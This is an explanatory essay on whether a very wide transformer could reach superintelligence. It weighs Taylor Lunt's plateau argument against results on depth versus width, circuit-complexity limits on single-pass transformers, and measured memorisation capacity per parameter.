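# Could a Wide Enough Language Model Be Superintelligent? Width, Cost and the Case for a Plateau

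## What is the claim about very wide language models?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Engineers can enlarge one by adding layers, which the signal passes through in order, or by widening the layers, so that each handles more values side by side. In September 2025, in the comments to *My AI Predictions for 2027* on the online forum LessWrong, Taylor G. Lunt (2025) was "not sure", but thought one could possibly build a language model "so extremely wide that it could cure cancer, be superintelligent, etc." Superintelligence here means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Lunt added that training and running such a network would be "so exorbitantly expensive that you shouldn't bother", and that language models would therefore plateau "compared to less limited architectures".

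Lunt, a programmer, wrote the post to argue against *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI overtakes human coders, then human researchers, and becomes superintelligent, all within about a year. Lunt thought this was far too fast, mainly because he expected language models to plateau, and he listed dated predictions of his own. He made the remark about width when readers pressed him on why models would plateau. He said he had a layman's understanding of the models' internals and was "just guessing" in his forecasts. The remark is an aside in a longer argument, so some of the reasoning behind it has to come from elsewhere in his writing.

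### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of processing over many layers. Lunt uses GPT-3 as an example, which is useful because OpenAI published its dimensions in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training, also called weights), 96 layers, and a model width of 12,288.

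The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, here a list of 12,288 numbers. Every layer then revises every vector in two stages. Attention comes first and brings in information from earlier tokens: in "Anna lent Tom her bicycle and he", the vector for "he" can take up information from the vector for "Tom". The feed-forward layer comes second and works on each token's vector alone. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights to get 49,152 intermediate values, passes each value through a simple curve that holds many of them near zero, and multiplies the result by a second table to get back to 12,288 numbers. With x for the vector, W₁ and W₂ for the two tables and f for the curve, the step is roughly

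x → x + W₂ f(W₁x)

which means that a feed-forward layer adds something to the vector and leaves the old contents in the sum. After the last layer the network turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. That is one forward pass. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and starts another pass.

"Width" in a transformer can therefore mean either the size of the vector that each token carries (12,288 in GPT-3) or the size of the feed-forward layer's interior (49,152). *how does gpt 3 spend its 175b parameters*, a post that rebuilds the model's parameter count from its dimensions, quotes OpenAI's rule that the feed-forward layer is four times as wide as the vector. Lunt's figure for GPT-3 "at the widest" is the 49,152. The feed-forward layer's two tables hold about 1.2 billion weights in each layer, or 116 billion over all 96 layers, which is two-thirds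 of the model. Much of a model's knowledge is stored in these tables, so widening the feed-forward layers largely adds room for more of it.

Depth, unlike width, lets a model calculate in steps. All 49,152 values in one feed-forward layer are computed at the same time, so none of them can depend on another. If the second step of a calculation needs the result of the first, it has to happen in a later layer or a later pass.

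Designers choose a model's proportions, and around 2020 they favoured width over depth. *mGPT* (2022), a paper on a multilingual model, compares versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 of similar size. The GPT-2 model has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, while the GPT-3 model has 24 layers and a width of 2,048. The largest GPT-3 has eight times as many layers as the smallest and is sixteen times as wide. Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), has 80 layers and a width of 16,384, which makes it shallower and wider than the largest GPT-3.

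### Too wide, too shallow, too linear

Lunt described GPT-3 as an "insanely wide, very shallow network". He granted that engineers had good reasons for this shape, since graphics chips run wide networks efficiently and deep ones are apparently hard to train. But he thought it limited what the network could compute, because a network of 96 layers cannot carry out a calculation of more than 96 steps before producing a token. It could not, for example, count the steps of a long Collatz sequence unless it had memorised the answer.

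He also thinks memorising can keep a model from forming general ideas. People cannot store the whole internet, so they have to reduce experience to general principles and discard the rest. A very wide model has less need to do this. It might hold one version of "correlation is not causation" in the region that deals with psychology research and a separate version in the region that deals with software testing, without ever forming the general idea. He wrote that the hope was for one genius and the result was "10,000 morons stapled together". Such a model would lack the links between distant fields that a single shared concept provides, and he thinks new ideas come from those links.

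Strictly, this complaint is more about a network's size than its shape. A narrow network with enough layers could also hold 175 billion weights, and it would have much the same room for memorised text. To show that width is the cause, one would have to compare wide and deep networks of equal size and find that the wide ones memorise more. Lunt does not make this comparison. His evidence is what he has seen while using the models for programming.

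The remaining objection in the post is that language models are "too linear". A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly to its own internal state, whereas in a transformer the signal goes from the first layer to the last and never back. A person working on a hard problem tries one approach, finds that it fails, and goes back to try another. A transformer can do something similar only across passes, by writing intermediate text and reading it back, which is called chain of thought. Lunt regards this as a hack that is better than nothing. He also wrote that the model's working memory vanishes between passes, which several commenters disputed.

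### Shallow and deep thinking

All of these objections support a distinction between two kinds of thinking, which Lunt defined differently in September's first post and in its sequel. In the first version, shallow thinking is recall plus simple logical processing. It includes arithmetic of any length and everything else people do by consciously manipulating information. Deep thinking happens when the unconscious mind makes a new and useful connection, as in a clever joke or a brilliant idea. Lunt held that language models had become much better at shallow thinking but hardly any better at deep thinking.

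The sequel, *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*, defines two kinds of thinking by how much computation they take. Deep thinking is the search that produces new "critical insights", which takes a lot of computation, and shallow thinking is the use of insights that somebody already has, which takes little. Lunt illustrates this with chess. There are at least 10^120 possible games, far too many to search, but a player who has learned to rule out obvious blunders faces something closer to 10^40. Each further pattern or rule of thumb cuts the space again. It took centuries of play to find those patterns, but a player who knows them can use them in a few minutes at the board.

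AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, shows both kinds of work in one system. It began with no human strategy and played millions of games against itself over three days of training. Lunt estimates that this training took 10 to 100 billion times more computation than playing one game with the finished program. He argues that the training procedure discovered the insights and that the finished network only applies them. A language model in use resembles the finished network. Lunt wants a machine that can do on demand, for any new problem, what AlphaGo Zero's training did for Go. He expects that to require a new architecture and much more computing power.

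Lunt uses the terms "polynomial" and "exponential" loosely, as he concedes in a footnote. Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, and curing cancer has no obvious input size. A bigger difficulty is that the distinction is hard to test. Lunt describes deep thinking as a class of strategies, not a class of problems. A language model that solves a hard problem may have searched its way to a new insight, or it may have reused one that a person wrote down somewhere in the training data. The two look alike from outside, so a sceptic can attribute almost any success to reuse.

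Lunt tried to get around this. For his post *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, he ran a pilot with three classic board games and three he had invented to resemble them. The players were a group of five people playing as one, a program that moved at random, and four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Over 90 games, GPT-5 came first with 27 points out of 30, ahead of the humans with 23.5. It won all ten of its games of Connect 4 and the invented game resembling it, the two simplest games. On chess and the invented chess variant, the humans led with 9.5 points out of ten against GPT-5's 8. He took this as a sign that the models lack deep thinking, reasoning that complex games can't be solved by brute calculation.

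The result gives only limited support for that claim. The humans and GPT-5 played each game against each other once, so they met only twice on the two chess boards. The models had also improved on those boards, from 2.5 points out of ten for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8 for GPT-5, and the expected drop in performance on unfamiliar games did not appear. He called the experiment suggestive and said it could not prove anything definitively.

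### Width as the fault and as the remedy

The remark about an extremely wide model looks odd beside Lunt's post, which blamed width for shallow thinking and said that superintelligence "won't happen at all until we switch architectures". He was much less categorical in the comments, where he told Kokotajlo that "basically any architecture is technically sufficient if you scale it up enough", and told another reader that present networks would not suffice "unless perhaps scaled to an absurd level".

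The two positions are compatible if he means that a transformer could reach superintelligence in principle, but only at a scale nobody will pay for. "Won't happen at all" would then mean that it won't happen in practice. His sequel supports this reading, since he estimates there that present models have at most a millionth of the computing power that deep thinking would need. The positions still don't fit together completely. If width encourages a network to memorise where it should generalise, more width should make the problem worse, and it is unclear why extreme width should lead to a cure for cancer. Presumably he thinks that enough parallel computation makes up for the missing steps, though he does not say so explicitly.

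His recipe for making any architecture sufficient also differs from the one in the remark about width. It calls for an enormous ChatGPT, vast amounts of data and gigabytes of stored text for the model to consult. The stored text acts as an external memory, which lets one pass build on the results of another. A network that is merely very wide has neither the added data nor the memory. By the sequel, he no longer relied on width and argued that the missing ingredient was "online learning", meaning weights that keep changing while the system works on a problem. He named the same limit again in a comment in January 2026.

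One commenter on Lunt's post argued the opposite, that language models "are not nearly wide enough" and so have an impoverished picture of any given situation. The commenter compared them with the human brain, which is much wider than GPT-3 and possibly shallower. Another commenter, joseph_c, had calculated that the chain of neurons behind a conscious reaction is at most 200 long, because a reaction takes about 200 milliseconds and a neuron needs about one millisecond to influence its neighbours. Lunt replied that nobody does deep thinking in a fifth of a second, and that over minutes or hours the brain recirculates signals, which makes the chain much longer. That answer is reasonable, but it makes his case depend on recurrence rather than width.

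In this exchange, Lunt asked readers to imagine a far-future model with so much biology and chemistry in its huge feed-forward layers that a single layer works out a cure for cancer. The input so far is "the cure for cancer". The layer finds the cure among many other things, but its output is narrow and the details do not seem relevant to the next word, so the layer does not pass them on. On the next pass the input is "the cure for cancer is", and the same layer has to find the cure again. Lunt called this a toy example and an exaggeration, since a feed-forward layer would not cure cancer on its own. He meant it to show that work done inside a layer can go unused later, and he afterwards said that he was concerned more about repeated computation than about lost information. The example also depends on a severe bottleneck. At one point he supposed an output a thousand times narrower than the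 layer's interior, whereas in GPT-3 it is four times narrower.

### Four claims and two kinds of plateau

The remark about an extremely wide model combines four claims, and a reader could accept some and reject others. The first is that a wide enough network has some setting of its weights that would make it produce a cure for cancer, or superintelligent answers generally. The second is that training could find that setting, given data that people have or could collect. This does not follow from the first, because training adjusts weights to fit examples, and nobody has examples of a cure. The third is Lunt's claim that the network would be too expensive to train and run, which presupposes some idea of how wide it must be. The fourth is that other architectures would get further for the same money.

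To show that language models lose on cost, someone has to show that an alternative achieves the same result more cheaply, not just that width is expensive. Lunt acknowledges that the alternatives may be expensive too. He notes that recurrent models are hard to train and cost more to run because their steps cannot proceed in parallel. The deep-thinking machine in his sequel would need roughly as much computation for each new problem as a present-day training run.

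Lunt uses "plateau" in two senses. In the absolute sense, language models plateau when more money, data and computing power bring no further progress. In the relative sense, they may keep improving, but a rival design improves more per dollar. His comment about width uses the relative sense, since it describes language models plateauing "compared to" something else. He uses the absolute sense in a footnote to the first post, where he says that language models are "already plateauing" and that gains in reasoning and agency, which he counts as lying outside the model, have hidden this.

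A steady rise in what language models can do would be evidence against an absolute plateau but not against the relative claim, which compares language models with a competitor. The definition of a language model also matters. Lunt doubts that the name would still fit a network that kept an internal state from one pass to the next. If engineers added such a state to a transformer and it did better, he could say that a less limited architecture had outperformed language models, while the engineers might call it the next language model.

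## Can a wide enough network represent any answer in a single pass?

In a weak sense, it can. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error above zero. There is then a network with only one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) that stays within the margin over the whole range. Such a network computes

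g(x) = a₁f(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂f(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_N f(w_N·x + b_N)

where N is the width, f is the simple curve inside each unit, and the other letters apart from x are weights. A common choice for f is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. The theorem sets no upper limit on N, and it gives no way of finding the weights.

Lunt's first claim holds because a language model has finitely many possible inputs. The model reads a limited number of tokens from a limited vocabulary, so any rule that assigns a next token to every prompt amounts to a very long list, which a wide enough network can reproduce. If a cure for cancer exists and somebody could write it down, some setting of the weights would make the network write it.

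Width hardly matters for a single answer. A tiny network can produce the same 2,000 tokens in response to every prompt, and those tokens could describe a cure if whoever set the weights already knew it. But Lunt said "superintelligent", and a superintelligent network has to be right about an enormous range of questions, including ones nobody had thought of when the weights were set.

### The lookup table and its size

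The simplest network that can represent any answer is a lookup table. Suppose the input consists of n yes/no facts, written as ones and zeros. There are 2^n possible input patterns, and each gets its own hidden unit. If a unit's pattern contains k ones, the unit adds the inputs that should be one, subtracts the inputs that should be zero, and then subtracts k − 1. The total is 1 when the input matches the pattern and zero or less otherwise, and ReLU sets negative totals to zero. For the pattern 1, 0, 1, the unit computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1, which is 1 for that input and 0 for the input 1, 1, 1. Exactly one unit is active for each input, and its outgoing weight stores the answer.

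This works for every function of n facts, but each added fact doubles the number of units.

| Yes/no facts | Units in the table | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 times the width of GPT-3's widest layer |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7 × 10^18 times the number of weights in GPT-3 |
| 300 | 2.0 × 10^90 | 10 billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe |

GPT-3's widest layer has 49,152 values, enough for a table with one entry for every combination of 15 yes/no facts. All 96 layers together have room for a table of 22 facts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 19-token sentence carries about as much information as 300 yes/no facts.

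A cleverer design than a table would not help with most functions. A table for n facts can be filled in 2^(2^n) ways, while a network with W weights of b bits each has only 2^(Wb) possible settings. The network can therefore represent every function of n facts only if Wb is at least 2^n. For 100 facts and 16-bit weights, that means at least about 8 × 10^28 weights, whether the network is deep or wide. A network of practical size can only represent functions with some regularity that it can exploit. Language and biology have plenty of regularity, since GPT-3 would not work at all without it. Width and depth differ in the kinds of regularity they exploit efficiently.

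### Functions that need depth

Matus Telgarsky found a family of functions that a deep network handles easily and a shallow one does not. Start with a function on the numbers from 0 to 1 that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, like the outline of a tent. Two ReLU units can draw it:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

The graph of t(t(x)) has two tents, the graph of t(t(t(x))) has four, and k applications of t give a sawtooth with 2^k straight pieces. Twenty layers of two units each therefore produce more than a million pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend to the graph, so the same sawtooth requires more than a million units.

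Telgarsky proved a general result in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016). As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states it, for every large enough L there is a function that a network can compute with a depth and a number of units both on the order of L², but that no network with at most L layers and 2^L units can approximate closely. The shallower network cannot bend at enough of the triangles' edges, so it cuts straight across a constant fraction of the triangles. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) summarises an earlier version, from 2015, that concerns classification. A network with two units in each of 2k layers makes no errors, while a shallow one keeps a constant error rate unless its size is exponential in k.

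Adding one layer can exponentially reduce the width a network needs. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir describe a function that depends, roughly, only on a point's distance from the centre. A small three-layer network can compute it by adding up the squares of the coordinates and then applying a one-variable function to the sum. A two-layer network has to build the same round shape from straight ridges, and it can't exceed a certain accuracy unless its width is exponential in the number of coordinates. The result holds for nearly every kind of unit in use.

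These proofs show that width can be an extremely poor substitute for depth. They don't show that this is true for any particular useful task, because Telgarsky, Eldan and Shamir chose their functions to bring out the difference. Eldan and Shamir's result also concerns only networks of two and three layers, and GPT-3 has far more. Telgarsky's general theorem covers much deeper networks, but it only guarantees that some function is out of their reach, not that the function is useful. The relevant question for a language model is which useful tasks need more than around a hundred layers.

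### What fits in a fixed number of layers

Complexity theorists study this question with circuits, which are networks of simple gates with no loops. A threshold gate checks whether at least a set number of its inputs are on. A problem is in the class TC0 if it can be solved by circuits of these gates, one for each input length n, where the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n (such as n² or n³) and the longest path through the circuit stays within a fixed limit however large n gets. Roughly, TC0 contains whatever a reasonable number of simple processors can compute together in a fixed number of rounds. Multiplying two long numbers and finding which side won a vote are both in TC0.

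Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve anything outside TC0 in one pass. They assume that the number of digits in each of the network's internal values grows at most with the logarithm of the input length. That is enough digits to identify any position in the text, but too few to encode the whole text in a single number. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can then imitate each layer, so 96 layers need a circuit about 96 times as deep, and that depth still doesn't grow with the input.

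Their proof rules out many problems if certain unproven but widely held conjectures are true. One conjecture is that TC0 is smaller than P, the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input length. If so, no single pass can reliably solve systems of linear equations of every size, or work out what follows from every list of if-then rules, however long. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, more speculatively, that similar limits apply to any architecture that is as easy to run in parallel. The parallelism that makes transformers fast to train would then also limit what they can compute.

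*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that widening a fixed-depth transformer does not get it out of TC0, as long as the width grows only as a fixed power of the input length. It also shows that letting the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length is enough for two kinds of problem that fixed depth presumably can't handle.

The first is keeping track of a changing state, such as the order of five cups that someone keeps swapping. In the comments on his post, Lunt argued that a network needs more layers as the text gets longer, because a conclusion drawn at one token can only be used at the next token one layer later. Depth does have to grow for this kind of task, but far more slowly than he argued. The network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so doubling the text adds only one round. The construction in the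 paper that uses the fewest layers needs 4 per doubling, plus 5. GPT-3's 96 layers would then be enough for about 4 million tokens.

The second problem, graph connectivity, is to decide whether a map of points and links contains a route from one given point to another. The network first finds which points are directly linked. Each further round joins pairs of known routes end to end, doubling the reach from one link to two, then four, then eight. With this method, 32 layers are enough for a map of 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion points. Merrill and Sabharwal call the 80-layer limit practically unbounded. But their method also needs n³ blank filler tokens as working space for a map of n points. That is about 2 million tokens for 128 points and 10^28 for 2.1 billion, so an 80-layer network would run out of space for filler tokens long before it needed more layers.

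They also trained transformers on a state-tracking task to see whether the theory holds for networks that have to learn. The input was a series of shuffles of five objects, and the network had to give the combined result after each one. One set of models had a width of 512 and 6 to 24 layers, and the other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. Every 4.8 extra layers doubled the length of series that a model could handle with at least 95% accuracy, while doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. On the fitted lines, a 24-layer model of width 512 handles around 310 shuffles, and a 6-layer model would need a width of several hundred trillion to match it. That width is extrapolated very far from the four tested, but the trend within the tested range is clear and matches the theory's prediction.

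Merrill and Sabharwal later made this limit exact. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), they showed that transformers of fixed depth, given enough filler tokens, can solve every problem in TC0 and no others. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), Svete, Merrill and colleagues found that once the network's numbers are precise enough, a padded transformer of constant width can solve the same class of problems as one whose width grows with the input. Repeating the layers, however, lets the network solve larger classes of problems. The filler tokens already allow a great deal of parallel computation, which helps explain why widening the network doesn't enlarge the class.

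These results concern reasoning over long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal note that width may matter more than depth for tasks that draw heavily on knowledge or that split easily into independent parts. Much cancer research might be like that.

### Problems that have to be done in order

Some problems seem to need depth that grows much faster than the logarithm of the input size. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem parallel if circuits of polynomial size can solve it with depth that grows only as some power of that logarithm, and inherently serial otherwise. The parallel problems make up the class TC, of which TC0 is the shallowest part. Their hypothesis is that many important tasks in machine learning, including reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems, need more sequential computation, and that adding parallel computation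 alone will not be enough. In their sudoku example, a stack of easy puzzles can take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the easy ones, because each blank in the hard puzzle depends on the others.

A simple example is Rule 110, a procedure that turns one row of ones and zeros into the next. Each new cell depends on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. It becomes 0 if those three cells are 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. Rule 110 has only eight cases, but with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Predicting a cell many rows down is therefore as hard as any problem in P, and nobody knows how to skip most of the rows in between.

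A wide network can skip some rows. A cell k rows down depends on 2k + 1 cells in the starting row, so a table with 2^(2k+1) entries can give its value in one lookup. Moving down seven rows at once takes 32,768 entries, which would fit in one of GPT-3's feed-forward layers. If attention gathered the right 15 cells each time, and every layer moved down seven rows, 96 layers could cover 672 rows. But moving down 14 rows at once would take 537 million entries, and moving down all 672 would take 2^1345. With lookup tables, the number of rows a layer can skip grows only with the logarithm of its width.

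A recurrent network can do such work with very little width. In the earlier example, five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways. A network that works through a series of shuffles one at a time needs only a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, which it reuses at every step. Finding the combined result of ten shuffles in a single lookup would take 120^10 entries, or about 6 × 10^20. This problem does not count as inherently serial, because combining the shuffles in pairs reduces the depth to the logarithm of their number, but it shows how much storage a network can save by reusing a small table.

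The hypothesis depends on TC being smaller than P, which nobody has proved. If the two classes were equal, every problem in P, including Rule 110, would have an efficient parallel solution. Most complexity theorists would be astonished by this, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their formal distinction would then no longer hold.

They acknowledge two further limits, which matter more in practice. Their results describe the worst case, so a parallel method might still solve most of the instances people meet. An approximate answer may also be easy to compute in parallel even when the exact one is not. They consider following every molecule in a gas to be a serial problem, but predicting the gas's pressure doesn't require it.

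Their case is also stronger for some tasks than for others. For Rule 110, it rests on a proof that the problem is among the hardest in P. For mathematical questions, it rests on the resemblance between school word problems and arithmetic circuits, which are hard to evaluate in parallel when they are very deep. But a school word problem takes only a handful of steps, well within the depth of a large language model. Cancer research probably includes both work that looks serial, such as simulating how a protein moves, and work that doesn't, such as recalling which drugs bind to it.

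### Lunt's Collatz example

Lunt illustrated the limits of a single pass with the Collatz procedure: halve a number if it is even, and if it is odd, multiply it by three and add one. Starting from 27, the sequence goes 82, 41, 124 and so on, reaching 1 after 111 steps. GPT-3 has 96 layers, fewer than the number of steps, so on Lunt's reasoning it could give the step count only from memory.

The comparison assumes that one layer does one step, but a layer can often do more. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so a halving always follows. Merging the two steps shortens the run from 111 steps to 70, which is already fewer than 96. If a layer also did all the halvings in a row at once, the run would take 41 rounds. A table can shorten it further. In the merged version, a number's last ten binary digits determine which branch each of the next ten steps takes, so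 a table with 1,024 entries allows leaps of ten steps. Seven leaps would cover the run from 27, with an extra check near the end to detect when the sequence reaches 1.

On the other hand, a single step may take several layers. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for dividing one small whole number by another uses seven. Because the number of layers per step isn't fixed, comparing 111 steps with 96 layers is inconclusive. The step count also depends on the definition of "stopping time", the term Lunt used in asking about 27. Mathematicians often define it as the number of steps until the sequence first falls below its starting point, which for 27 is 96.

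Lunt's exception for memorised answers is correct. Someone worked out the 111 steps long ago, and a network that has stored the result only needs to match "27" and return "111", which takes one layer. At one unit per number, GPT-3's widest layer could store the step counts for every starting number up to 49,152. The theorems about TC0 don't rule this out, because they concern a general method for inputs of every length, while a table covers a fixed list. Complexity theorists have to exclude unlimited memorising explicitly because, as Svete and colleagues point out, if a separate network could have the right answers built in for each input length, the resulting family could solve problems that no computer program can solve.

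The example works better with large numbers. On average, each odd number in a Collatz sequence leads to one tripling and two halvings, which together multiply it by about three quarters. A number with 100 digits therefore takes around 800 rounds, or 2,400 steps, to reach 1. No table could list all the 100-digit numbers, and shortcuts that skip ten or twenty steps at a time still use up many layers. A single pass through 96 layers would very probably fail on most of these numbers. The only evidence for this is that nobody knows a good shortcut, whereas for Rule 110 there is a proof that a general shortcut would let every problem in P be solved quickly in parallel.

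### Is curing cancer an exponential problem?

In *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*, Lunt gives another reason to doubt that language models could cure cancer. He lists curing cancer, writing bestselling novels and improving computer chips among the problems that nobody can solve in polynomial time. He argues that finding a solution is usually much harder than recognising one. Otherwise, he writes, quoting the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, "Everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart".

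Aaronson was writing about whether P equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most experts expect that they differ. If so, some problems in NP have no fast method that gets every instance right. We can't conclude much about cancer from this, because curing it may not be one of those problems and doesn't fit the definition of NP well. Checking a proposed cure takes experiments and clinical trials, so a computer can't do it from a description alone. Doctors also already cure most cases of testicular cancer, and they learned how without searching through every possible treatment.

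Suppose Lunt is right anyway, and finding a cure means searching through 2^100 possible treatments. A machine that tests 10^18 of them per second would take about 40,000 years. Running it a thousand times longer would cover only ten more yes/no choices, whether the machine is a transformer or a recurrent network. Liu and colleagues limit their hypothesis for the same reason. For problems harder than P, they say, the total amount of computation becomes the main obstacle, and having enough sequential steps matters less. Exhaustive search is also easy to run in parallel, since no candidate has to wait for the result of another. If curing cancer were an exponential problem, that would be no reason to prefer a deep or recurrent network to a wide one.

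Such a problem becomes manageable only if shortcuts rule out most of the possibilities. Lunt makes this argument himself about chess and Go. AlphaGo Zero's trained network, which he likens to a language model, judges a Go position in a single pass, although the number of possible games is enormous. A fixed number of layers can therefore be enough to use good shortcuts in at least one exponential problem, but AlphaGo Zero first had to find those shortcuts in training.

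### A single question and an infinite family

Complexity classes are of little use for a single question. It has a fixed length and a fixed answer, so a circuit that ignores its input and prints the answer solves it with no depth. In that sense, every single question is in TC0, including "What cures cancer?" Merrill and Sabharwal similarly warn that their result applies only to large enough inputs, and that a transformer might easily solve the same problems when the inputs are short. The theorem doesn't specify how long the inputs must be.

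The theorems also treat a network's depth as fixed, but companies can add layers when they build a new language model. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and its successors may have twice as many, which would let them handle longer inputs in a single pass. The single-pass limit therefore holds for each model but can rise from one model to the next.

The theorems are a stronger objection to the idea of a superintelligent network. People would keep bringing it new and longer problems, and no table could list them all in advance. If the usual conjectures are right, some of these problems would need more sequential steps than a single pass allows, and the extra width needed to make up for the missing steps would grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's length. Lunt's extremely wide model would either fail on those problems or need more than one pass, as present models do when they write out a chain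 of thought.

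## Could training put a cure for cancer into a network's weights?

Training could put a cure into a network's weights in two ways. It could store a cure that doctors have already found and described, as it stores the capital of France, or it could produce one that nobody has found and the training data do not state. Lunt's remark about superintelligence depends on the second. But storage is easier to measure, and the measurements show how large a network has to be just to hold a wide range of facts that people have already written down.

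### Feed-forward layers as memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave an influential account of where a transformer keeps what it has learned. They rewrote the feed-forward step as a sum with one term for each unit:

W₂ f(W₁x) = f(k₁·x)v₁ + f(k₂·x)v₂ + … + f(k_N·x)v_N

Each "key" k is a row of the first table of weights, each "value" v is a column of the second, and N is the layer's width. When the token's vector x resembles a key, the layer adds that key's value to x. Widening the layer by one unit adds one key-value pair. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million of these pairs.

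Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten keys at random from each layer and collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in each key's texts and found at least one for all 160 keys. Keys in the lower layers often responded to a particular last word, such as "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers more often responded to a subject, such as television shows.

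The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues treated each value as a prediction of the next word and compared it with the actual next word in the text that best matched its key. In the upper layers the two agreed up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but too low for a dictionary with one fact per entry. A typical input activated hundreds of keys in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in it. A trained layer therefore blends many entries, unlike the lookup table described earlier, in which exactly one unit is active.

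Researchers still use this picture. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the feed-forward layer as a possible module for retrieving knowledge. But attention layers can store facts too. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) removed all the feed-forward layers and found that, with enough training, the attention layers stored just as many facts per parameter.

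### How much fits in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much models can store by training them on biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and a place of work that followed from the employer. Because the facts are random, a model has to store them to get them right, and the researchers know exactly how much there is to store. Each person's facts amount to 47.6 bits (a bit is one yes/no choice), plus a few bits for the name. The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters, and the biographies covered up to 10 million people, with each fact presented 1,000 times in varied wording.

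The best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact was shown only 100 times, the best rate fell to about 1 bit per parameter. For models with at least two layers, the rate hardly depended on whether they were deep or wide. After further training on questions and answers, the models could use the facts to answer questions about a person, so they had done more than memorise sentences.

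Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits, or 11 per token. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of strings, and measured how many fewer bits were needed to encode each set with the trained model. This reduction grew with the size of the set until the model reached its capacity, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

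Shape again made little difference. Across 16 combinations of depth and width, the models averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights. The two lowest rates came from models at opposite extremes, one with eight layers and a width of 32 (2.86 bits) and the other with a single layer and a width of 256 (2.88 bits). Extra width and extra layers both give a network more memory because they add parameters.

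The figures of 2 and 3.6 differ at least partly because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit of the strings, and their models have nothing else to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the names and attributes, although their models also have to learn the English around them. The amount of training differed too. Morris and colleagues showed each model about 2 billion strings in total, including repeats, so their largest models would have seen each string about 20,000 times if the set was just large enough to fill them, compared with 1,000 times for the biographies.

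Neither figure holds in every setting. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted Morris and colleagues' method to small transformers that learned random answers to four-token problems, and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. For facts that a model can use to answer questions, 2 bits is probably the better guide.

### Storing the biomedical literature

These rates allow a rough estimate of how large a network would have to be to hold everything that biomedical researchers have published. Suppose there are 40 million papers, about the number of records in PubMed, with 5,000 words each, for a total of 200 billion words. Good compression reduces English to about one bit per character, or about 7 bits per word, including the space after it.

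The facts alone take up much less space than the text, because papers repeat one another and much of their wording adds no information. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and textbooks together have 20.5 billion words but less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 0.7 bits per word.

| What the network stores | Bits | Parameters at 1 bit each | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters at 3.6 bits each |
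|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 140 billion | 140 billion | 70 billion | 39 billion |
| Full text | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 700 billion | 390 billion |

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would have room for the facts at any of the three rates. Storing the full text would take two to eight times as many parameters.

The estimate for facts may be too low. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a calculation by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. But that is only about six times as many parameters as GPT-3 has.

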